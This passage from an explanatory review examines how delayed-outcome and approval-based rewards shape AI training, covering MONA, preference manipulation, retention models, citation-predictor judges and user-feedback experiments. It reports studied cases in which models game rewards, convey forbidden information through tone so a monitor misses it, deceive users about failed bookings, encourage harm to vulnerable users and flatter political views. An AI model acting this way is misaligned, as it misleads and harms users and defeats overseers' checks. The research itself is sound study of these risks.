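where $a_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without looking at what actually happened. The name MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The trained system can still work towards distant goals, but only by steps whose purpose the overseer can see. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or later rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. A MONA agent does still have an incentive to impress the overseer now.

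Three experiments compared ordinary training with MONA. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the task they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which made the coding step easy. The model earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. With the same rewards, MONA led to a lower measured reward but better code.

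In another, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

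The remaining experiment varied how far ahead the agent planned. An agent on a grid had to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. It could collect the reward twice if it first pushed a block in front of the camera. An agent that planned one step ahead did not learn the trick, and the trick became more common as the planning horizon grew.

Planning one step ahead did not prevent manipulation when approval depended on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, the model was trained only to write summaries, and a second model that was not being trained made the decisions. Farquhar and colleagues used the results of those decisions as the approval for each summary. The summaries again came to convey nationality through tone. This case is the closest to a citation reward, because the model's reward depended on a decision it did not make, and it learned to influence that decision.

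The loan task differs from Liang and colleagues' shop in its outcome measure, which was wrong because it rewarded using information that the designers had forbidden. In the shop, the outcome measured something the customer wanted.

Farquhar and colleagues reply to Liang and colleagues. They think rewarding predicted usefulness is safer for future, superhuman systems, and that better oversight should deal with misleading answers. But they concede that MONA does nothing to stop a model from telling users what they want to hear in a single reply, which is how the shopping chatbot went wrong. So which side is right depends largely on whether an overseer can recognise a misleading answer without seeing the outcome. The 200 shoppers could not, although an overseer with the full product table would have found it much easier.

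MONA is also unlikely to discover anything like the move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts in 2016. Silver and Sutton see the same drawback in human prejudgement. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for present systems, because they think developers can probably still detect and correct reward hacking in them.

A developer chooses separately how long to wait for an outcome and how many actions to credit for it. The developer can wait a year to count a paper's citations and then credit only that paper, so earlier papers get no credit for preparing its audience. But if a developer credits every message from the past month when a user returns, each message gets a share of the reward for what later messages achieve, which rewards multi-step plans.

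### Changing what people want

Hindsight feedback assumes that the person judging the outcome still wants what they wanted at the start. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, the AI's actions can change a person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same person may therefore score the same action differently at different times.

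Their main example is Bob, who does not want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories. If it does so anyway, he scores the first one at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at 100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. A recommender that plans more than two steps ahead does best by converting Bob, and one with a shorter horizon has no reason to. More generally, if influence costs $C$ at first and then adds $g$ to the reward at every later step, it pays over $H$ steps when

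$$(H-1)\,g > C.$$

Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for a broader class of cases in which the change is permanent and each moment's reward reflects the person's preferences at that moment. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than is possible without the change, influence becomes the best policy once the horizon is long enough.

Asking Bob for a single verdict at the end makes this worse, because once converted he approves of everything, including the step that converted him. Influencing him therefore raises the reward even over one step. Carroll and colleagues describe such retrospective scoring as "carte blanche" for influence. Liang and colleagues' method avoids the problem in the shop because a customer who needs an 8K television before the purchase still needs one afterwards. One could not assume that what a person wants would stay the same after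 a month of conversations about politics or about whether to leave a partner.

A longer horizon can also remove an incentive to manipulate. Clickbait earns a click today but makes users trust the recommendations less, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Clickbait leaves users annoyed, however, whereas Bob ends up pleased. Waiting therefore discourages influence that people come to regret but rewards influence they come to endorse, even if they would have rejected it beforehand.

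Some influence of that sort is good. People hire teachers and therapists to change them, and an important paper may change what scientists think is worth studying. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve. Each either rewarded undesirable influence in at least one case or was so cautious that doing nothing could be the only acceptable policy. Their deliberately simple examples prove that such incentives can exist. Training experiments are needed to find out how often AIs learn to act on them.

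### Two models of return visits

A more specific defence of retention is that people may scroll for an hour on impulse, but perhaps they come back next week only if the visit was worth it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a model in which this is true. Each user has an impulsive "system 1" and a deliberate "system 2", whose judgement counts as the user's real interest. System 2 decides whether to visit, but during the visit system 1 can keep the user there after system 2 would have left, much as people keep eating crisps after they meant to stop.

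Four quantities describe the visit. Each item is worth $v$ on average to system 2 while its interest lasts, and the time spent on an item would be worth $W$ elsewhere. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability $q$. Each item also hooks system 1 with probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. A user who visits can expect

$$\text{net value} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \text{items consumed} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

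Moreishness lowers the value of a visit and raises the number of items consumed. For example, suppose $v = 1.5$ and $q = 0.8$, so system 2 wants five items on average, and users' outside options $W$ are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5.

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per visit | Net value to a user with $W = 1$ | Share of users who visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.50 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.50 | 75% |
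| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.17 | 52% |
| 0.8 | 9.0 | Does not visit | 33% |

A developer who rewards long visits will choose the most moreish content. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for a single user, if only moreishness can vary, the level that maximises consumption gives the user a net value of exactly zero. Any further increase makes the user quit abruptly. A developer who also tracks how many people visit, or how often, can detect the harm much earlier, because users with better things to do leave first.

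This conclusion depends on system 2 controlling the decision to visit and correctly forecasting the value of a visit. Kleinberg and colleagues leave out habit formation and addiction. They also note that content embedded in other sites can bring people to a platform before system 2 can refuse. A push notification might do something similar. Their model also shows another weakness of engagement that probably affects return visits too. People may watch a long series of instructional videos because no short one solved their problem. Similarly, a chatbot that fixes a problem properly gives the user one less reason to come back.

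Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, allow impulse to cause return visits as well. In their model, every past session raises the rate at which a user comes back, and the effect then fades:

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t'<t}\left[\alpha_1\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1(t-t')} + \alpha_2\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2(t-t')}\right]$$

Here $\lambda(t)$ is the rate of visits at time $t$, $\mu$ is the rate without any past sessions, and the sum runs over the times $t'$ of those sessions. A session directly triggers $\alpha_1$ extra visits on average through impulse and $\alpha_2$ through value, and both depend on what the user saw. The impulse effect fades at rate $\beta_1$ and the value effect at rate $\beta_2$. Agarwal and colleagues assume that impulse fades faster.

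Under that assumption, waiting helps. Suppose a moreish session has $\alpha_1 = 0.4$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.1$, while a useful one has $\alpha_1 = 0.05$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.35$. The table gives the total visits each session directly triggers, and how many of those come more than one unit of time later.

| Session | All visits | Later visits if impulse fades faster ($\beta_1=4$, $\beta_2=1$) | Later visits if value fades faster ($\beta_1=1$, $\beta_2=4$) |
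|---|---|---|---|
| Moreish | 0.50 | 0.044 | 0.149 |
| Useful | 0.40 | 0.130 | 0.025 |

A reward for all visits favours the moreish session. Ignoring early visits reverses that preference if impulse fades faster than the value that first brought the user in, but strengthens it if a habit outlasts that value. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that a platform could maximise its daily active users, a common business target, by making every session so moreish that people keep returning on impulse. They propose using return times to estimate what each user values, and ranking content by that estimate.

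Agarwal and colleagues prove that such an estimate is possible in principle, given enough data on the pattern of visits, if the two effects fade at different rates. However, the mathematics only separates a fast effect from a slow one. Calling the slow one "value" is an assumption about people, and they say that they do not model long-term addiction. Checking that assumption requires experiments that measure users' welfare.

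The proof also requires that the content a user sees does not depend on the timing of that user's past visits. A recommender that keeps learning from each user's return times violates this condition. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on data simulated from their own model. It recovered users' preferences well unless the two effects faded at the same rate. One test used about a million sessions from a single simulated user. A real person visiting ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many, so in practice a developer would have to pool data from similar users, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest.

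### When delay helps and when it harms

Delay helps most when a false promise is exposed before the developer measures the signal, when only the output containing that promise gets the credit, and when the people judging the output still want the same things as before. A self-contained piece of code that someone runs every day comes close to meeting these conditions. A companion chatbot trained on monthly retention may fail all three, since it talks to the same person every day, its messages share the credit for retention, and its users may come to want whatever it offers.

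A fixed predictor, such as one built from old citation records, avoids some of these dangers. Readers' responses to the model's work don't affect the reward, so the model can't increase it by changing what scientists want. Farquhar and colleagues rank sources of approval by how much they depend on real outcomes. They put an overseer's own predictions at the safe end and a replay of the actual outcome, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning, at the other.

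They also consider handing the judgement to a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, and describe how this could fail in the loan task. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly expect a high score, and bid accordingly without telling anyone about the problem. Similarly, if hype earned citations in the past, a citation predictor could reward it in new ideas that nobody has read yet. A fixed predictor also preserves the tastes of the period it learned from. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, and give the example of a therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences, which keeps encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question.

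Training on real readers' responses lets them correct such a predictor, since they can ignore work that it overrated. But the model's outputs also influence the readers whose responses will train the next version. Suppose a slightly flattering chatbot makes its users a little fonder of flattery. The next round of data will show a stronger preference for it, and the next version will flatter more. A short planning horizon does not prevent this drift, because it can build up over many rounds of training without any model planning it. Retraining on fresh preferences may not reverse it either because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, people whose preferences have already changed may ask for more of the same.

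A developer could look for drift in users' tastes by having both regular users and people who have never used the system judge the same outputs. If only the regular users prefer the newer outputs, they may have learned to appreciate something good, or the system may have changed their taste for the worse. Their return visits would look the same in both cases.

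## Training experiments with citation records

Tong and colleagues trained one model to predict citations and used its predictions to reward another that generates research ideas, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. Their results are good evidence that a model can learn to predict citations, but much weaker evidence that a model rewarded with those predictions proposes better science.

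### Training the judge

Tong and colleagues paired papers from the same narrow subject category with similar dates, and kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the larger count. For example, a paper with 30 citations could be paired with one that had 21, but not with one that had 25. Of the 720,341 pairs, 83% were from physics.

The predictor, called Scientific Judge, is a language model that reads both titles and abstracts, writes out some reasoning and picks a paper. It produces eight answers for each pair. The reward for answer $i$ is

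$$r_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if it picks the more cited paper}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and training compares each answer with the rest of its group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If six of the eight answers are right, training reinforces each right answer with a weight of about 0.58 and discourages each wrong one with a weight of 1.73.

The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data. These pairs were easier than the training pairs, since their citation counts differed by at least 32 and by at least half of the larger count. The judge saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the first paper would score 0. The table shows results for the best judge, which has 30 billion parameters.

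| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Peer-review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention scores | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the main test. The judge beat it by only 11 pairs out of 1,000, too few to establish which model is better, and GPT-5.4 did better on computer science (87.5% against 83.5%). The judge's improvement over its own starting point is clearer evidence that it learned something from the citation records, though part of that improvement may come from learning to ignore the order of the papers. One small model scored 5.3% before training, far below chance, and 61.9% afterwards.

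The judge's training data may also have included information about how famous some older papers became. In one published example, it chose a 2010 particle physics paper partly because the paper's technique "has become a standard tool", which could only be known after the fact. The 2025 papers are a better test, especially the 194 pairs from September to December, after the release of the models that Tong and colleagues started from. Accuracy on those pairs still rose from 69.6% to 81.4%, so memorized outcomes cannot explain the whole result. But the citation counts date from July 2026, when these papers were between seven and eleven months old. The test therefore measures how well the judge predicts early popularity, which may differ from lasting influence.

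### Quality or appeal

The peer-review result shows that the judge can tell acclaimed work from clear rejections, but few decisions about what to research next are that easy. The test used submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and included only the top and bottom 10% of each year's ratings. Tong and colleagues had already dropped papers on which reviewers lacked confidence or disagreed. The typical pair differed by 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, and in one example a theoretical paper rated 10 was paired with a paper rated 0.

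The attention scores come from Altmetric, a service that tracks mentions in social media, news, blogs, policy documents and patents. A judge trained only on citations picked the paper with more attention 86.3% of the time. It may have learned to recognise good work, which attracts both citations and attention. It may also, or instead, have learned what sort of paper appeals to people. Separating these explanations would require pairs in which the better paper received less attention, such as an obscure finding that held up and a celebrated one that failed to replicate.

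The judge's written reasoning includes both kinds of consideration. The judge predicted more citations for Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models than for a paper on extracting structured information from text, partly because of Gemini's "brand power". In another case, it chose a new training algorithm over a method for generating training data because it expected algorithms to stay in use longer.

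A judge model's written reasoning may not show what determined its choice. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model rewarded for picking the better of two ideas and answering in the right format. Late in training, its reasoning grew much longer and then disappeared, leaving answers of nine tokens (word fragments). Its reward soon returned to the earlier level. The paper calls this reward hacking, although the model lost only its explanations and kept its accuracy.

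Tong and colleagues ran two controls to test whether the judge was relying on well-known authors or fashionable fields. In one, both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subject category and quarter of the year (541 pairs). In the other, a text-comparison model had rated the two papers as close in topic (245 pairs). Training on citations still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points across the two controls and two sizes of judge, so the judge was not relying entirely on these shortcuts. The controls don't rule out the appeal of the abstract as an explanation, because the same scientist can write a catchy abstract and a dull one on the same topic.

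Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, object that this kind of judge compares papers with different goals, so topic popularity and the phrasing of results can affect its judgments. They used a language model to extract the research goal and central idea, but not the results, from each of about 100,000 computer science papers. A reward model then predicted each paper's citation class, out of five ranging from almost no citations per year to 40 or more. It chose the right class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5, and was within one class 90.6% of the time.

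So ideas without their results still contain a good deal of information about citations. Some of that information may be about the topic's popularity, because Kale and colleagues adjusted the counts for a paper's age but not for its subfield, and the stated goal reveals the topic.

### Journals instead of citations

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, reject citations as a training signal. They argue that citations take years to accumulate, depend on a journal's prestige and the authors' networks, and are unavailable when reviewers make their decisions. They instead use "institutional traces", the record of which journals published which papers. A few editors and reviewers who have read a paper decide whether to accept it, so exposure probably distorts acceptance less than it distorts citations.

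Experts sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers. Gong and colleagues reduced each article to a short pitch with its research question and theory, leaving out methods, results, authors and journal. They then trained language models on 2,000 to 5,600 pitches per field to name the journal's tier without writing out any reasoning. The best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, and guessing would score 25% in any field.

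In management research, they also asked people to judge 120 of the pitches.

| Who predicted the tier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 11 leading language models (average) | 31.1% |
| 174 junior researchers (average) | 31.7% |
| 48 journal editors and board members (average) | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of the 48 | 41.6% |
| Best model trained on journal records | 59.2% |

The vote covers only the 89 pitches on which one tier won outright. The experts barely agreed about tiers, though they agreed somewhat more about which pitches were stronger.

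This result is striking, but the comparison favours the model. It had learned from 4,479 labelled examples, while the experts judged without the methods and results that editors normally see. Each pitch also received only about three expert ratings. The model was better at predicting where an article had appeared, but not necessarily at judging merit. Gong and colleagues warn that the model may inherit journals' preference for incremental work.

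Two further tests show how much these predictors depend on their training material. When Gong and colleagues shortened the pitches to brief statements of the idea, a large model's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but a small model's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, evidently because it had relied on features of the longer text. In the other test, a model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent work, while one trained on newer articles scored 58.3%. The model trained on older articles also placed about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, because standards had risen since its training data appeared.

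Reinforcement learning with written reasoning reached only 40.3% on the management pitches. Gong and colleagues suggest that much of this judgement is tacit, so models learn it better from examples than by reasoning to an answer. They trained only evaluators and did not use them to reward a generator.

*ReviewGuard* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position, that a reviewing model should learn from later citations because reviewers' consensus is too short-sighted. It converts a paper's citation count $c$ into a target rating and rewards the model for a rating $r$ near that target:

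$$\hat c = \min\left(10, \frac{c}{5}\right), \qquad R = 10 - 1.8\,|r-\hat c| + \text{bonus}.$$

The model earns a 4-point bonus for a sufficiently favourable rating of a paper that later passes 150 citations. Under this formula, the correct rating for any paper with at least 50 citations is 10. If the model rated a paper 3 because of a serious flaw, and the paper later collected 60 citations, the reward would be 10 − 12.6 = −2.6 before any clipping, so the model would learn to overlook flaws that citing authors overlook.

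### Rewarding the idea generator

Tong and colleagues used their judge to train Scientific Thinker, a model that reads a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. It writes eight candidates for each paper. The judge compares every candidate with every other, which takes 28 comparisons, and the reward is the candidate's win rate:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} s(o_i,o_j)$$

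Here $G=8$, and $s(o_i,o_j)$ is 1 if idea $o_i$ beats idea $o_j$ and 0 otherwise. An idea that wins five of its seven comparisons scores 0.71.

The win rate avoids the problem of heavy-tailed counts, but the average reward in a group is always 0.5, however good the ideas are, because every comparison has exactly one winner. A developer therefore cannot use the average reward to tell whether training is working, and has to evaluate the ideas some other way.

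Tong and colleagues had three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, choose by majority vote between an idea from the trained generator and one from the same generator before training. Each test used 200 starting papers. The training reward came from the smaller judge, which had 4 billion parameters and had scored 77.3% on the main citation test. To find out what the citation data contributed, they also trained generators using rewards from a copy of that judge that had not been trained on citation data.

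| Generator with 30 billion parameters, rewarded by | Wins, papers from January–July 2025 | Wins, papers from August–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Same judge without citation training | 73.0% | 70.5% |

A generator that had learned nothing would win about half the time, so 23 of the 31.5 percentage points of improvement on the earlier papers appeared without any citation data. The citation training added 17 wins out of 200 on the earlier papers and 25 on the later ones. This contribution is probably real, but most of the gain came from writing ideas that an ordinary language model predicts people will cite.

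The trained generator's ideas also won an average of 54.2% of comparisons with the three evaluators' own ideas, up from 30.3% before training. They won 61.0% against GPT-5.2, 58.5% against GLM-5 and 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro.

All these figures depend on language models' judgments, and the evaluators answered the same question as the judge used in training, which was which of two papers would have more citations. Tong and colleagues defend the panel by noting that it picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. But people wrote those papers, and their citation counts differed widely, so that accuracy may not hold for ideas from a generator trained to win such comparisons. If language models in general favor some way of writing, the judge will reward it and the evaluators will approve of it. In one published example, Gemini 3 Pro preferred the trained generator's idea partly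 because it was "better-branded".

The judge learned from abstracts of finished papers, whose authors had usually done the experiments they described. The generator has done no experiments, but it writes abstracts in the same style and reports successful results. In the published examples, the untrained generator does this too. The generator can invent impressive results without the months of work that real ones take, and a judge that treats such results as a sign of future citations rewards it for doing so.

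Kale and colleagues avoid some of this by removing results from the ideas they score. They first trained their generator to imitate ideas from real papers, then rewarded each idea it produced from 0 to 5 according to its predicted citation class. The four ideas in each training group shared one research goal, so a popular goal could not favor one idea over another, although a fashionable method still could. The evaluation compared each new idea with a real paper's idea for the same goal and gave weight to how well cited that paper was. The share of ideas judged impactful was 30.66% for the original model, 26.61% after imitation and 51.66% after reinforcement learning. This supports the finding that generators can learn from predicted citations, but the ideas were again judged without being carried out.

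### When scientists judge the ideas

Language models may be poor substitutes for scientists in judging research ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research showing that their reliability as judges varies greatly between tasks and that their paper reviews give too little weight to novelty. *TIGER* allows a more direct comparison. It had two PhD researchers and three language models each rate the same 2,000 ideas, then trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores.

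Reward models trained on one researcher's ratings matched the other researcher's ranking of two ideas about 75% of the time. Those trained on the language models' ratings matched the researchers' rankings only 46% to 67% of the time. Two people are a tiny sample, and some of the gap may be because the language models rated ideas by a more detailed procedure. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a panel of language models can stand in for working scientists.

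*TIGER* rewards a generator for predicted taste and subtracts penalties for a list of faults:

$$R = s_{\text{taste}} - (\text{penalties for quality, format and length})$$

Before the reward model scores an idea, another model rewrites it in neutral language so that persuasive wording alone doesn't raise the score. A separate quality judge penalises ideas that are unoriginal, impractical, unimportant or incoherent. It also penalises ideas that present expected outcomes as established results, a fault that training on citations can encourage.

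Each researcher then compared ideas from their own generator with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, without knowing which was which. One preferred their own generator's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30. The combined 36 wins out of 60 are encouraging but could be luck, since chance alone would produce at least that many about 8% of the time. The three language models chose their own generators' ideas in 43, 46 and 52 of 76 pairs.

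One version of the generator kept the taste reward but dropped the quality judge. The language model whose ratings had trained the reward model preferred the full system's ideas to this version's in 69 of 76 pairs. This result bears on overoptimisation, because the generator had been trained on predictions of that same rater's taste. The comparison does not establish that training made the ideas worse, because it did not include the untrained model. It also concerns one rater's taste, not citations.

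Tong and colleagues trained their generator for only one pass through 4,000 papers, which may be too little for such problems to develop. A stronger test would train the generator for much longer, save it at several points and have scientists compare the ideas from each version. If the judge kept rating later ideas higher after scientists had stopped doing so, the generator would be exploiting the judge's errors.

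### Carrying out the ideas

Even scientists' opinions of an idea can be a poor guide to what happens when someone tries it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out. Experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running experiments and writing a short paper, and they could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Other experts reviewed the finished work without knowing where the idea came from, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with earlier expert ratings of the ideas alone.

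| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, experts rated the AI ideas significantly higher than the human ideas on every measure. Afterwards the AI ideas scored lower on every measure, although with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores did fall significantly more than the human ideas' scores. Scores before and after the experiments were mostly only weakly correlated. Excitement is the measure closest to predicted citations because it includes expected impact. Among AI ideas, its correlation was moderately negative, so the proposals rated more exciting tended to become less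 exciting projects.

Reviewers who saw only the ideas often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of the finished projects could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. The AI also tended to propose ambitious studies with human participants, which excited some of the early reviewers. In six projects the researchers replaced these studies with automatic evaluation to save time and money, but excluding those projects from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

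The ideas all concerned ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models, so the gap may be a different size in newer systems or other fields. The final scores are also reviewers' opinions and don't measure whether anyone used the work. But the study shows that comparing proposals can favour the worse ideas. Tong and colleagues used such comparisons both to train their generator and to evaluate it.

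Si and colleagues suggest training predictors on the results of completed experiments, or using those results directly as rewards. The obstacle is the amount of expert time required. One pass of training on the scale used by Tong and colleagues, with eight ideas for each of 4,000 papers, produces 32,000 ideas. At 103 hours each, experts would need about 3.3 million hours to carry them all out, unless AI agents could run the experiments reliably. Testing a few dozen randomly chosen ideas generated before and after training would take a few thousand hours, about as much as Si and colleagues needed for their study.

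## Training experiments with audience approval

A citation predictor learns from readers who never saw the trained model's work. Other researchers have trained models on the reactions of an audience that does see it, such as users rating a chatbot, shoppers choosing between sales pitches, or a juror weighing a case. Most of these audiences are language models. Training usually made the trained models better at winning approval, but it often also made them more dishonest or more willing to encourage harm, by amounts that varied widely.

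### Thumbs up and thumbs down

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in training chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also used ratings of this kind in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then trained the chatbot to imitate the best-rated conversations and avoid the worst-rated ones, and used the newly trained model to produce the next round of conversations.

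| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user is tempted by drugs, theft or violence | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | Claim the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Action advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | A user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

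Before training, the model flattered users' politics but showed little other harmful behaviour. Other harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew worse. However, every simulated user rewarded it at first, so the experiment's design partly determined the result.

A more informative test made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage these users and gave everyone else sensible advice, even when gameable users were only 2% of the total. The reason is simple. Suppose a fraction $f$ of users are gameable, and the model can treat them in one way ($\pi_G$) and everyone else in another ($\pi_N$). The average reward is

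$$(1-f)\,R_N(\pi_N) + f\,R_G(\pi_G).$$

If the model can tell gameable users from the rest, it can maximise the reward from each group separately, so the best way to treat gameable users doesn't depend on their share of users, $f$. A smaller $f$ only makes that treatment harder for training to find. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) point out in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* that the selection of examples made it easier to find. Each round drew 160 conversations and kept the ten best and the ten worst. If 2% of users were gameable, they would account for about three of the 160 conversations, and if those three earned the highest ratings, they would make up nearly a third of the examples to imitate.

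The model recognised gameable users from background notes in its prompt, which described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It also targeted such users when the notes did not call them gullible. A commercial chatbot that remembers past conversations could have similar clues.

Real users sometimes reward such replies. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this received a thumbs up more often than average. This supports the assumption behind the simulation, but people who rate conversations may be unusual, and the study measured the potential for harm more than harm itself. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations,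 about one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. That is well below 2%, although Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the targeting weakened as gameable users became rarer.

### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in therapy conversations fell only a little. The model's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity improved, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was under control.

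In some runs, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Users who decide to stay at home may never learn that the tool had failed, whereas those with a false confirmation will eventually find out.

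The trained models' written reasoning was not much help either. It nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

### Does the problem shrink in larger models?

Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Eshuijs and colleagues studied model size more systematically by training 11 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three of the four settings, with half of the simulated users gameable. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than the others, then calculated the rank correlation between that gap and model size.

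| Setting | Correlation between size and targeted harm |
|---|---|
| Therapy talk | −0.84 |
| Action advice | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models therefore did less targeted harm in one setting and more in the other two. Therapy talk and action advice are similar tasks, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed the action-advice task step by step to find out why the results differed. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the link between size and greater harm. The results came close to those for therapy talk once the prompt explicitly described vulnerable users and their writing style no longer revealed their vulnerability. Larger models seem better at heeding an explicit warning that a user is vulnerable, but also better at noticing from a user's tone that they want approval.

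In therapy talk, safety training mattered more than model size. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size did little or no harm. The training method may also have limited the harm. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same prompt, so a harmful reply could be reinforced only if the model already produced it fairly often. Williams and colleagues picked the highest- and lowest-scoring examples from a much larger pool, where a rare harmful example that scored well could have a large effect on training.

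A developer could not easily have predicted which models would become harmful. Three models from one family showed no targeted harm at the start, yet one of them ended up worse than the smallest models in that family. Of seven safety benchmarks, only the one for flattery strongly predicted harm in action advice, and it did not predict harm in therapy talk. All 11 models are far smaller and older than today's leading models. The results can't be extrapolated to those leading models because the effect of size changes direction between tasks.

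### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines competition for an audience rather than interactions with individual users. Models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social-media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The models' instructions were to be as appealing as possible while staying faithful to the source.

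GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, many with biographies taken from films. One was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages about the same item, wrote down some thoughts and chose one message. El and Zou trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by two methods. Rejection fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback also teaches it to predict what the audience thought:

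$$\text{loss} = -\log \pi(m_{\text{win}}\mid a) \;-\; \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{20}\log \pi(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2).$$

Here $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities, $a$ is the source text, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two messages, and $t_i$ is what character $i$ thought of them. El and Zou set $\lambda$ to 1, and setting it to 0 would reduce the method to rejection fine-tuning. Both methods optimize only mildly, since they make one pass through the data and choose the better of only two messages.

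The table gives each trained model's gain, then the rate of one kind of harm before and after training. The gain is the excess win rate, which is how many percentage points above 50% the model scored in head-to-head contests with the untrained model. A gain of 6 means the trained model won 56% of the contests.

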